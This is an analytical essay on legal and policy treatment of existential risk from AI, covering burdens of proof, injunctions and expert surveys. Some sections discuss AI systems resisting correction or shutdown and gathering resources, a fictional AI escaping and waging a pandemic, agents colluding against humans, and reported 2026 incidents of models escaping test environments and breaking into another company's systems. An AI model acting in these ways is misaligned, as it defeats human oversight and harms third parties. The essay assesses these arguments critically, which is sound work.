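# Legal and policy assessments of existential risk from advanced technology

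## What is being claimed, and who has to judge it?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its future prospects. Since 1945 people have feared such an outcome from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, particle colliders and now, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). Courts, legislatures, government agencies and the analysts who advise them have to decide how seriously to take these fears and what, if anything, to do about them.

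The claim about AI, in its plainest form, is that people may build systems more capable than themselves, fail to keep control of them, and die or lose their say over the future as a result. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. Other researchers think this claim is wrong or a distraction.

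The claim is awkward for law, which mostly deals with harms that have already happened to someone. There is no past case to examine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that existential risk is "something that has never happened in all of human history". Compensation would also be impossible. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) considered the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics expected to produce a planet-destroying black hole. He noted that no legal rule would prevent a suit for damages after the planet's destruction. The obstacle would be practical, because no one would be left to compensate.

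Proof may also come too late to use. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop the blasting of bedrock that had already damaged a neighbour's property, and invited the neighbour to apply again if enough evidence built up. That answer is sensible for blasting but useless to someone who fears the end of the world. As Johnson puts it, only the obliteration of "the court, the parties, and the planet" would confirm the black-hole theory. Years of safe running would not prove the collider safe for the year after. The AI claim is somewhat easier to check, because researchers can test some of its steps on existing systems, though they cannot test the last one.

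### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

People often use the word "existential" for events of very different size. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which set off much of the academic work on the subject, applied the term to an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes, although people would still be alive in the last two.

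Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human being dies. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will go extinct at some point anyway, if only when the universe runs down, so people must be afraid of extinction that comes early. People can also disagree about what counts as extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, note that some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and that others would see people who had uploaded their minds to computers as humanity's continuation. Bostrom's wording protects "intelligent life", so it might not cover a future in which machines replaced us and flourished. Ord, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks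 just about humanity*, also allows that successors to *Homo sapiens* could have value. A legislator who promised to protect the public from existential risk would presumably want humans themselves to survive.

Congress has taken the narrow view, defining "existential risk" in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title as only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Ord would therefore count a permanent world dictatorship as existential, but the US government would have to classify it as a "global catastrophic risk", the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it might be best to separate extinction risk from existential risk. This seems right for legal purposes, because a court can in principle say what it would mean for everyone to die, whereas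 a loss of "potential" depends on a view of what a desirable future would be, as Beard and colleagues acknowledge.

A global catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction, although the two are discussed in similar terms. One definition, which Willis and colleagues take from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 met that threshold, and humanity recovered. With some eight billion people alive today, 10 million deaths would be about one person in 800, and the survivors would still have governments, hospitals and courts.

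Evidence that AI could help cause a disaster of that size is therefore not yet evidence that it could end the species. Someone has to supply the steps between. There are candidates: Willis and colleagues observe that a collapse of civilisation could leave survivors unable to deflect an asteroid, or in possession of pathogens and nuclear materials that they could no longer manage. But these are further claims and need their own support. (Statutes on AI muddy the water a little more, since the "catastrophic" risks they regulate usually start far below even the 10 million mark.)

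### Possible, likely, and worth acting on

Much of the public argument about extinction does not separate the questions of whether the harm is possible, how likely it is, and what anyone should do about it. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

We can show that a harm is possible just by describing a mechanism consistent with what we know. This is a low standard, and a harm that meets it could have a one in ten chance of occurring or a one in ten billion chance.

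Estimating likelihood requires a record of past events, a tested model or, failing those, somebody's judgement. Willis and colleagues use past craters and astronomical observation to estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres across hits Earth roughly once in 10 million years. For AI, they give no such figure and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", partly because it depends on what people decide to do. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, explains that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake may be many times greater.

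Even if everyone agreed on the probability of an existential catastrophe, say one in a hundred, they could still disagree about what to do. That decision also depends on what prevention would cost, who would pay for it, whether it would work, and how much the lives of people not yet born should count. Campaigners sometimes argue that a technology must be stopped because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, while sceptics sometimes argue that it should be left alone because nobody has shown that one is likely. Both arguments need a further premise about how to act when the facts are unclear, and the real disagreement is usually about that premise.

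The division also matters for who gets to decide. Physicists or computer scientists can judge whether a harm is possible and how likely it is, but they have no special authority on what risks the public should bear. In 2008, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the collider for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson reads her opinion as pointing the plaintiffs to the political process as the place to resolve what was essentially a policy disagreement.

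### How sure each decision-maker must be

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In a civil case, it normally rests on the plaintiff, the person who sues. In a 1982 New York case that Johnson cites, patients at a psychiatric hospital asked a federal court to keep a homeless shelter from opening next door. The judge accepted that courts may stop a life-threatening activity before anyone has been hurt, but refused the injunction because the patients had not met their burden. Because the evidence about extinction may well not settle the question, the side that carries the burden starts at a serious disadvantage.

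The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that the fact in dispute is more likely than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The standard applies to whatever fact the law makes decisive, so a civil plaintiff does not always have to show that extinction is more likely than not. A plaintiff who claims that a company ran an unreasonable risk must persuade the court that the risk probably existed and was unreasonable, but the risk itself might be only one in a hundred. A risk that small would not be enough if the plaintiff had to prove that the injury will happen.

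Most litigation over AI risk is American, and the legal rules below are broadly those of the US federal courts. Other systems differ in detail. Many continental European courts, for instance, ask whether the judge is convinced rather than using a balance of probabilities. But judges there have comparable powers to halt dangerous activity, according to Johnson.

| Decision-maker | Question to answer | How convincing the evidence must be | If the evidence settles nothing |
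|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Has the defendant wronged this plaintiff, or is the defendant about to? | More likely than not, in most cases | The plaintiff usually loses |
| Criminal court | Did the accused commit every element of the offence? | Beyond reasonable doubt | The accused goes free |
| Judge admitting expert evidence | Is the opinion relevant and reliably derived? | More likely than not that it meets the test | The expert does not testify |
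| Court reviewing an agency | Did the agency keep to its statute and give reasons that fit the record? | Enough to make the decision reasonable; the judge need not agree with it | The challenger usually loses |
| Legislature | Is this law worth passing? | No legal standard; a majority must vote for it | Members may act or wait |
| Policy analyst | How large is the risk, how good is the evidence, and what are the options? | No fixed standard | The analyst reports the uncertainty |

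A criminal court is the least likely of these to try the extinction claim directly. But the claim can come up when protesters charged with blocking a building plead necessity, the defence that they broke a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. American states differ on whether the defendant must prove necessity or the prosecution must disprove it.

Before any of this, a civil plaintiff must establish standing by showing a sufficient injury of their own, actual or threatened. In federal court, the injury must be concrete, the defendant's conduct must have caused it or be the source of the threat, and a ruling must be able to relieve it. A future injury must be imminent, or there must be a substantial risk of it. A plaintiff is not disqualified merely because the threatened harm would kill everyone else too. Imminence is harder to show, at least where the danger is supposed to come from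 machines that nobody has built yet.

Money after the event would be useless, so the remedy that matters is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. American courts rarely grant one against a mere chance of injury, outside a few settings such as domestic violence and trade secrets. Johnson offers two explanations. First, the facts in an ordinary case are plain and the law is in dispute. Longer opening hours at an airport, for example, will certainly mean more noise, and the judge only has to decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet. With a feared accident, the judge has to rule on facts that do not exist yet. Second, safety regulations or the police usually deal with the danger before anyone needs a judge. This second explanation loses its force where no regulator is in charge.

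Courts can, however, stop an activity even when the feared disaster is unlikely. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a railway company that wanted to stop a coal mine in eastern Kentucky from removing the underground pillars beneath a mountainside above its line. The trial judge had refused because he thought a fatal landslide was too unlikely to happen just as a train passed. The appeals court agreed that the odds were against a disaster but reversed his decision because a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson considers the reasoning highly applicable to the black-hole case. It probably applies less widely than the phrase suggests, because the trial judge had found it possible, and even probable, that the ground would slip, and the uncertainty was about whether a train would be underneath. In a claim about extinction, it is also uncertain whether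 the hazard itself would arise.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a full trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case goes on. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. In the most generous version of this test, the plaintiff need only raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. If the alleged harm is human extinction, the balance always does, so the case depends on whether the question is serious. Johnson thinks a judge has little hope of working that out unaided in a hearing that may come ten days after notice. The generous version is now less secure, because in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable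 harm is likely, not just possible. Appeals courts disagree about how much of the older test survives.

The judge therefore turns to experts, but must first decide which ones to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, expert opinion is admissible only if it is relevant and reliably derived, and one sign of reliability is that other people can test the theory. This criterion is hard to apply to a theory of existential catastrophe, because the decisive test would kill everyone. Disinterested experts are also scarce. Johnson writes that the only people qualified to judge the safety of a leading-edge experiment are often those involved in it.

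Judges who review a government agency have an easier task, because they do not decide the scientific question afresh. In a 1980 case about the carcinogen benzene, the Supreme Court held that an agency may make cautious assumptions and risk "error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". But the Court struck down the benzene limit because an agency must first show that the existing risk is significant, and this one had not.

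A legislature can act without proof in the legal sense. Its members may rely on testimony, their constituents' fears or a hunch, and American courts will generally uphold an ordinary economic regulation if it has any conceivable rational basis. Courts require a stronger justification when a law restricts something like free speech. Congress requires little evidence of itself when the stakes are low, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 shows. According to the U.S. Code, Congress listed accidental or intentional threats from "emerging technologies" beside nuclear war and supervolcanoes, made no finding on how likely any of them was, and ordered a report within a year and another every ten years. The possibility of these threats was enough to justify the reports, which cost little. A law that halted a major industry would face much more resistance, even though its sponsors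 would have no formal burden of proof.

Willis and colleagues did the analysis that this statute called for. They were free to rate likelihood, consequences and the quality of the evidence separately, and to leave the likelihood of an AI catastrophe without a number, but a judge who finds the evidence just as thin still has to rule for one side.

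## What are the arguments that AI could threaten human survival, and how do sceptics answer them?

The best-known recent statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, meaning a machine better than every human at almost every mental task. El Louadi's critical study *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces this reasoning to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom in 2014. In the earlier version of the argument, machines improve themselves until they far surpass us, then destroy us because their aims differ from ours.

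The main argument depends on every one of its steps, so a sceptic needs to refute only one. But that may not rule out other threats to survival, because people could also use AI to make weapons or gradually hand over their affairs to it, and neither route depends on every step of the main argument.

### Could machines outstrip people?

Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He picks out three reasons they give for expecting superintelligence at some point. Some AI companies say they intend to build it and would profit if they did. AI systems could take over AI research and so speed up their own development. And no law of physics limits high intelligence to brains. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI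 could endanger humanity without matching humans at everything. A system that was superhuman only at designing pathogens might be enough.

Sceptics mostly dispute how fast and how far AI will progress. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that transistors are getting harder to shrink and that research is yielding less for the same effort. He thinks that anyone who predicts machines as far above us as we are above mice needs extraordinary evidence. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, discusses Thorstad's work and adds that researchers too readily infer general ability from success in games and on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

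Thorstad's objection counts against a runaway explosion of intelligence, but it counts for less against the premise itself, because machines could still surpass human ability slowly. Results since he wrote also give his objection little support. Up to the autumn of 2026, the leading models kept improving quickly on tests of mathematics, programming and long computer tasks, and some older tests have become too easy to tell them apart. Bareis and colleagues searched the literature in September 2024, so the papers they reviewed could not take account of this. Their complaint about benchmarks still stands, because a rising score shows that a model is better at the test but is weaker evidence about whether it could run a laboratory or an army.

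Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but reject the view that it is akin to a separate species that may become superintelligent. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes how researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then adopt the products and slowly adapt to them. Tests of a model do not measure whether the products are useful. According to a summary on an Aalborg University course page, the effects will unfold over decades, and existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control.

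The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that this moves too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "this is like past technologies", because the effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not a mere tool. The argument about adoption is persuasive for hospitals and insurance offices, which take years to change how they work, but it doesn't address the harm a dangerous model could do inside the company that made it, before anyone else adopts it.

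### Can anyone set or check a machine's goals?

The next premise is that developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they want, or find out which goals it has acquired. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Kraus explains that engineers create a large language model by setting up billions of numbers and running a months-long procedure that adjusts them while processing trillions of words. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line. The numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can tell from reading them how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

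Training also selects for behaviour rather than motives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left us craving ice cream. They argue that a system trained to be helpful and honest might similarly pick up an odd goal that produces helpful behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new setting.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and change course, as AI companies can. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini are more hopeful still. According to Bareis and colleagues, they argue that agents built on language models could help with three parts of the problem: developers reward the wrong thing, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and nobody can interpret its workings.

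AI systems might also do much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds this too strong, because near-future systems might be capable enough to offer useful ideas and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone, and that possibility is hard to rule out.

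The two sides disagree about whether safety methods that work on weak systems will still work on the first system that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think they will not, and compare relying on them to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. They do not explain why the methods would fail so suddenly. Kraus suspects that they assume a sudden jump in machine ability, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. If ability rises in small steps instead, engineers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Engineers can look for jumps between existing models, but they cannot test in advance whether one will occur between those models and the first that could defeat humanity.

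### Why would a machine resist us, and would it win?

A machine could endanger people without hating them. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and a system will not achieve its goal if someone switches it off. So a sufficiently capable system with almost any strong goal would have a reason to gather resources and resist correction. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system "wants" something, they mean that it acts in ways that bring about a result, whether or not it feels anything, as a chess engine protects its queen because doing so helps it win.

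Bareis and colleagues complain that much of the literature treats machines as if they were people. Many of the papers they read tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or free will, and assume that machines will acquire them. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it does not apply to the chess-engine version of the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, models a sudden loss of control without requiring the AI to intend anything. The system only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

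A better objection is that AI systems can have narrow goals, as a chess engine does. Companies have to sell useful products and comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act, so they may never produce a system with open-ended goals. But they are already trying to build agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, because customers might pay for them.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) describes the most prominent of the 2026 incidents that bear on this point. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer. These cases give courts and regulators direct evidence that AI agents can take serious, unauthorised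 action against a real third party, and that a leading developer's containment can fail.

They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test, so breaking into computers was presumably close to what their testers had asked for, and we do not need a drive for power to explain it. The models also did not stop OpenAI from reporting the incident to the public and to European regulators. The incident provides no evidence about most of the steps between a compromised server and human extinction.

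Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to try to show how an AI could threaten human survival. Their fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. They think a war between humanity and a superintelligence would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army, because the machine could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes.

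Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could stop Sable at each of the obstacles it gets past. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could check an agent's memory and messages for signs of malice. New weapons require experiments, and even a superintelligence might have to wait for the results. It might also face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from simulations and existing data, and that the other agents might side with each other instead of with humans.

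This last step has the least support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* borrows a fictitious scenario in which a superintelligence makes bioweapons and drones, and notes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to focus less on concrete scenarios and risk models. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody can name the winning plan in advance because a superintelligence could find strategies that no human anticipates. They may well be right, but their argument gives a judge or legislator very little to examine.

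### Would competition prevent restraint?

Developers who accept these arguments may still have reason to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the obstacle to stopping as a collective action problem. A company that stops alone falls behind, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on. The same reasoning applies to states. Sam Altman has said that superintelligence is probably the biggest danger to human survival, yet OpenAI, which he runs, is among the companies racing to build it.

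Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how strongly people would react. In the Sable story there is no meaningful AI regulation, the developer does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI caused a plague that lasts for years. In reality, job losses, scams or a bioterrorist attack might alarm the public well before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is not great at responding to shocks. Kraus says that assessing this claim would take another book.

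The July incident partly supports Kraus, since OpenAI disclosed it and regulators heard about it. But not every developer might have to disclose such an incident. The Institute for Law & AI cites recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

Alarm can also make a race worse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats AI as a break from all earlier technology, and concludes that the United States and its allies must not slow their defensive work while their adversaries speed up. Someone could therefore accept most of the case for extreme danger and still oppose a pause. Competition shows that a single company's good intentions are not enough, but it does not show that binding rules would fail, because they are the usual remedy for this kind of problem.

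### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Even an AI system that followed its instructions perfectly could be misused, for example to help someone make a pathogen. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers who work on existential risk, Bliss mentions easier access to knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, mass production of autonomous drones, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The obvious objection is that an attacker with the knowledge to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, some of which governments can control. But Bliss also reports concerns that governments regulate the DNA synthesis industry too lightly, so the controls may be weaker than the objection assumes.

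Killing everyone is also far harder than killing a great many people. Bliss describes an extinction-level pandemic as 500 times deadlier than COVID-19, but he gets that figure by scaling up COVID-19's reported death rate of one person in 500 to the whole population, not from evidence about pathogens. Legislators can probably understand misuse more easily than any other route to a global catastrophe, but anyone who claims that it could cause extinction has to explain why no group of people would survive.

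In the gradual version, companies let AI systems make more of their decisions because the systems are quick and cheap. Governments and armies follow because their rivals have. Workers and voters come to matter less to the people in power, and eventually nobody can reverse the change. This can happen without a machine rebelling or anyone launching an attack. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this type of risk "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive".

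A natural reply, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is that if change takes decades, institutions have decades to correct it. This is reassuring only if the institutions remain independent of what they are supposed to correct. A regulator that relied on AI for its analysis, or a legislature that relied on AI companies for tax revenue, might see the problem and still be unable to act. The gradual scenario also might not kill anyone, in which case it would fall outside Congress's definition of existential risk.

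The sceptics and the worriers come closest to agreeing here. Bareis and colleagues quote with approval a paper by Leggett that describes a "corporate market machine" that is already better than any human at manipulating individuals and whose purpose is to earn a return on capital. They want analysts to stop concentrating on the greatest possible harm and to ask how AI is embedded in society, including who owns the chips and data centres, what the infrastructure can support, and which laws apply. Almost none of the 81 papers dealt with these questions.

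This is good advice for anyone who studies the gradual version. It is only partly useful against a sudden loss of control, because a study of ownership and infrastructure would not reveal that a model had acquired a dangerous goal. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that futures with uncontrollable AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible prospects that policymakers should put first. Their evidence does not establish this, because they show that many published papers argue badly, not that the conclusion of those papers is false. They searched two publication databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and acknowledge that the search did not capture every view in the field.

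### How legal scholars took up the claim

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that law should regulate AI itself as well as its particular uses. Most earlier proposals dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. They observe that computer scientists had dominated the discussion of whether to regulate the technology itself, and that legal scholars had contributed little. Arbel's summary of the article gives the alignment problem as the main reason for doing so. If a system's goals are unreliable, it is dangerous before anyone chooses a use for it, and a rule about hiring software would not address that danger. They therefore favour oversight in advance, a mixture of legislation and litigation, and international cooperation.

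Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* makes a related case for regulators to anticipate catastrophes before there is a record of them. A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences that few people saw coming. Both proposals borrow the alignment premise from computer science. A lawyer who doubts that premise has less reason to regulate the technology as a whole, although misuse might still be a reason.

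*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against writing a new statute for each technological threat. It counts hundreds of such proposals a year at the federal level alone, and maintains that the law should not chase technology, however fast technology moves. The argument would apply even if the threat were real, because it concerns the harm that hurried law does to freedom and equal justice. That harm is a serious objection when a mistake can be corrected later, but the argument is harder to accept for extinction, which no later law could correct.

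Other critics object to the language of risk itself. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* describes a general turn to risk regulation, the approach governments use for chemicals and power stations. Regulators who take this approach try to measure harms across a population and reduce them to a tolerable level. Critics worry that it deals poorly with discrimination and insults to dignity, which are hard to add up, and that it tends to assume society will use the technology in some form. Extinction presents almost the opposite problem, because everyone can agree that it would be a harm but there are no past cases from which to measure it.

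Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reduce their uncertainty and make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks. According to oliviahelens, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their argument still leaves room for regulating AI. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, notes that it does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

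### Who gains from the claim?

Bareis and colleagues suspect that powerful companies talk up machines with human-level or greater abilities to raise their own value. A company that warns that its product might escape human control is also telling investors how powerful the product is. The suspicion is reasonable, but such warnings also expose companies to regulation and lawsuits, though an established company might not mind regulation that its smaller rivals could not afford. Some people who give these warnings, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also made their names in academic research.

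Bliss studied the people who have brought the claim into law. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a nonprofit founded in 2020 by students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. He also interviewed 53 people there and at other organisations. None of the people he met claimed that the world was highly likely to end soon. They said they worked on existential risk because it might affect enormous numbers of people and few others were working on it. One told him that anybody who proved AI was not a big safety risk "would be celebrated".

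Bliss estimated the field's funds at several billion dollars or more. One major donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of a fortune once worth $29 billion before a court convicted him of fraud. Bliss discloses that he generally agrees that existential risk matters and that he became an active participant in the field's discussions of strategy during the study. His interviews are good evidence that the lawyers are sincere, but they provide little evidence about donors' motives, and he did not set out to study the companies.

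By his account, the Legal Priorities Project first concentrated on engineered pandemics and moved to AI once it saw more openings for legal and political action there. Its members choose causes by asking how important, neglected and solvable they are. The number of lawyers working on AI is therefore growing partly because there are more opportunities for legal work, and we should not treat that growth as a measure of the danger.

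*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Reading more of that research might make them worry more, or people who are already worried may be more likely to take up the subject. The survey alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Courts look harder for independent support when a witness has a stake in the case, but they don't reject the testimony for that reason alone. Statements by AI companies and their executives seem to deserve the same treatment. A chief executive's prediction deserves little weight in either direction. A company's admission that its own model broke into somebody else's computers deserves more, because it is embarrassing and outsiders can check it.

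### Does the claim distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds an objection from the global South that wealthy parties who dwell on future suffering may ignore existing suffering. An interviewee told Bliss that lawmakers raise a similar objection, asking how they can think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat".

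Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

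In the first and third studies, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how much the headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that they distracted people from those harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

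| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they happened | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
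| Their likelihood within ten years | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third and largest study, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that reading about extinction does not make the public care less about bias or misinformation in the short run.

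Arguments about extinction may not lead the public to do much about the risk either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations with an interest in public campaigning, but their result fits the finding that people put nearer harms first.

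However, the critics worry mainly about distracting lawmakers and officials, whose time is much more limited than a survey respondent's capacity for concern. Bareis and colleagues cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of advanced models and which the governor rejected. Critics said that such bills pulled the American debate towards speculative threats. An experiment with headlines cannot show whether a committee that spends a month on extinction drops a bill on biased hiring software. Researchers would have to track bills, budgets and staff hours to find out.

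## Where do the probabilities of extinction come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Every published probability of extinction from AI depends on somebody's judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Researchers gather these judgements through expert elicitation, which means asking informed people structured questions and combining their answers.

Someone asked for the probability of extinction may rely on intuition or break the event into steps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, a 20% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 1%. If the forecaster doubles the last two guesses, the answer is 4%, and no data can show which version is better. Researchers who ask the question also have to choose whom to ask, what outcome to describe, whether to set a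 date, and how to combine hundreds of answers into one figure.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They worded the extinction question in several ways. In the most general version, which set no deadline, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

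A few high answers can produce the gap between 5% and 16.2%. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 16.2%. If the most worried researcher says 95% instead, the mean rises to 22.2% and the median stays at 5%. The mean makes sense if each respondent seems equally likely to be right, while the median is safer if the extreme answers seem careless. A journalist can honestly report either if it is labelled correctly. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean, but the actual mean was 16.2%.

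AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people like round numbers and only 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped back. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

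Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across versions of the question. Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of the technology itself. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the answer was 2098. If a change of wording can move experts' forecasts about their own field by 56 years, their figures for extinction cannot be very precise.

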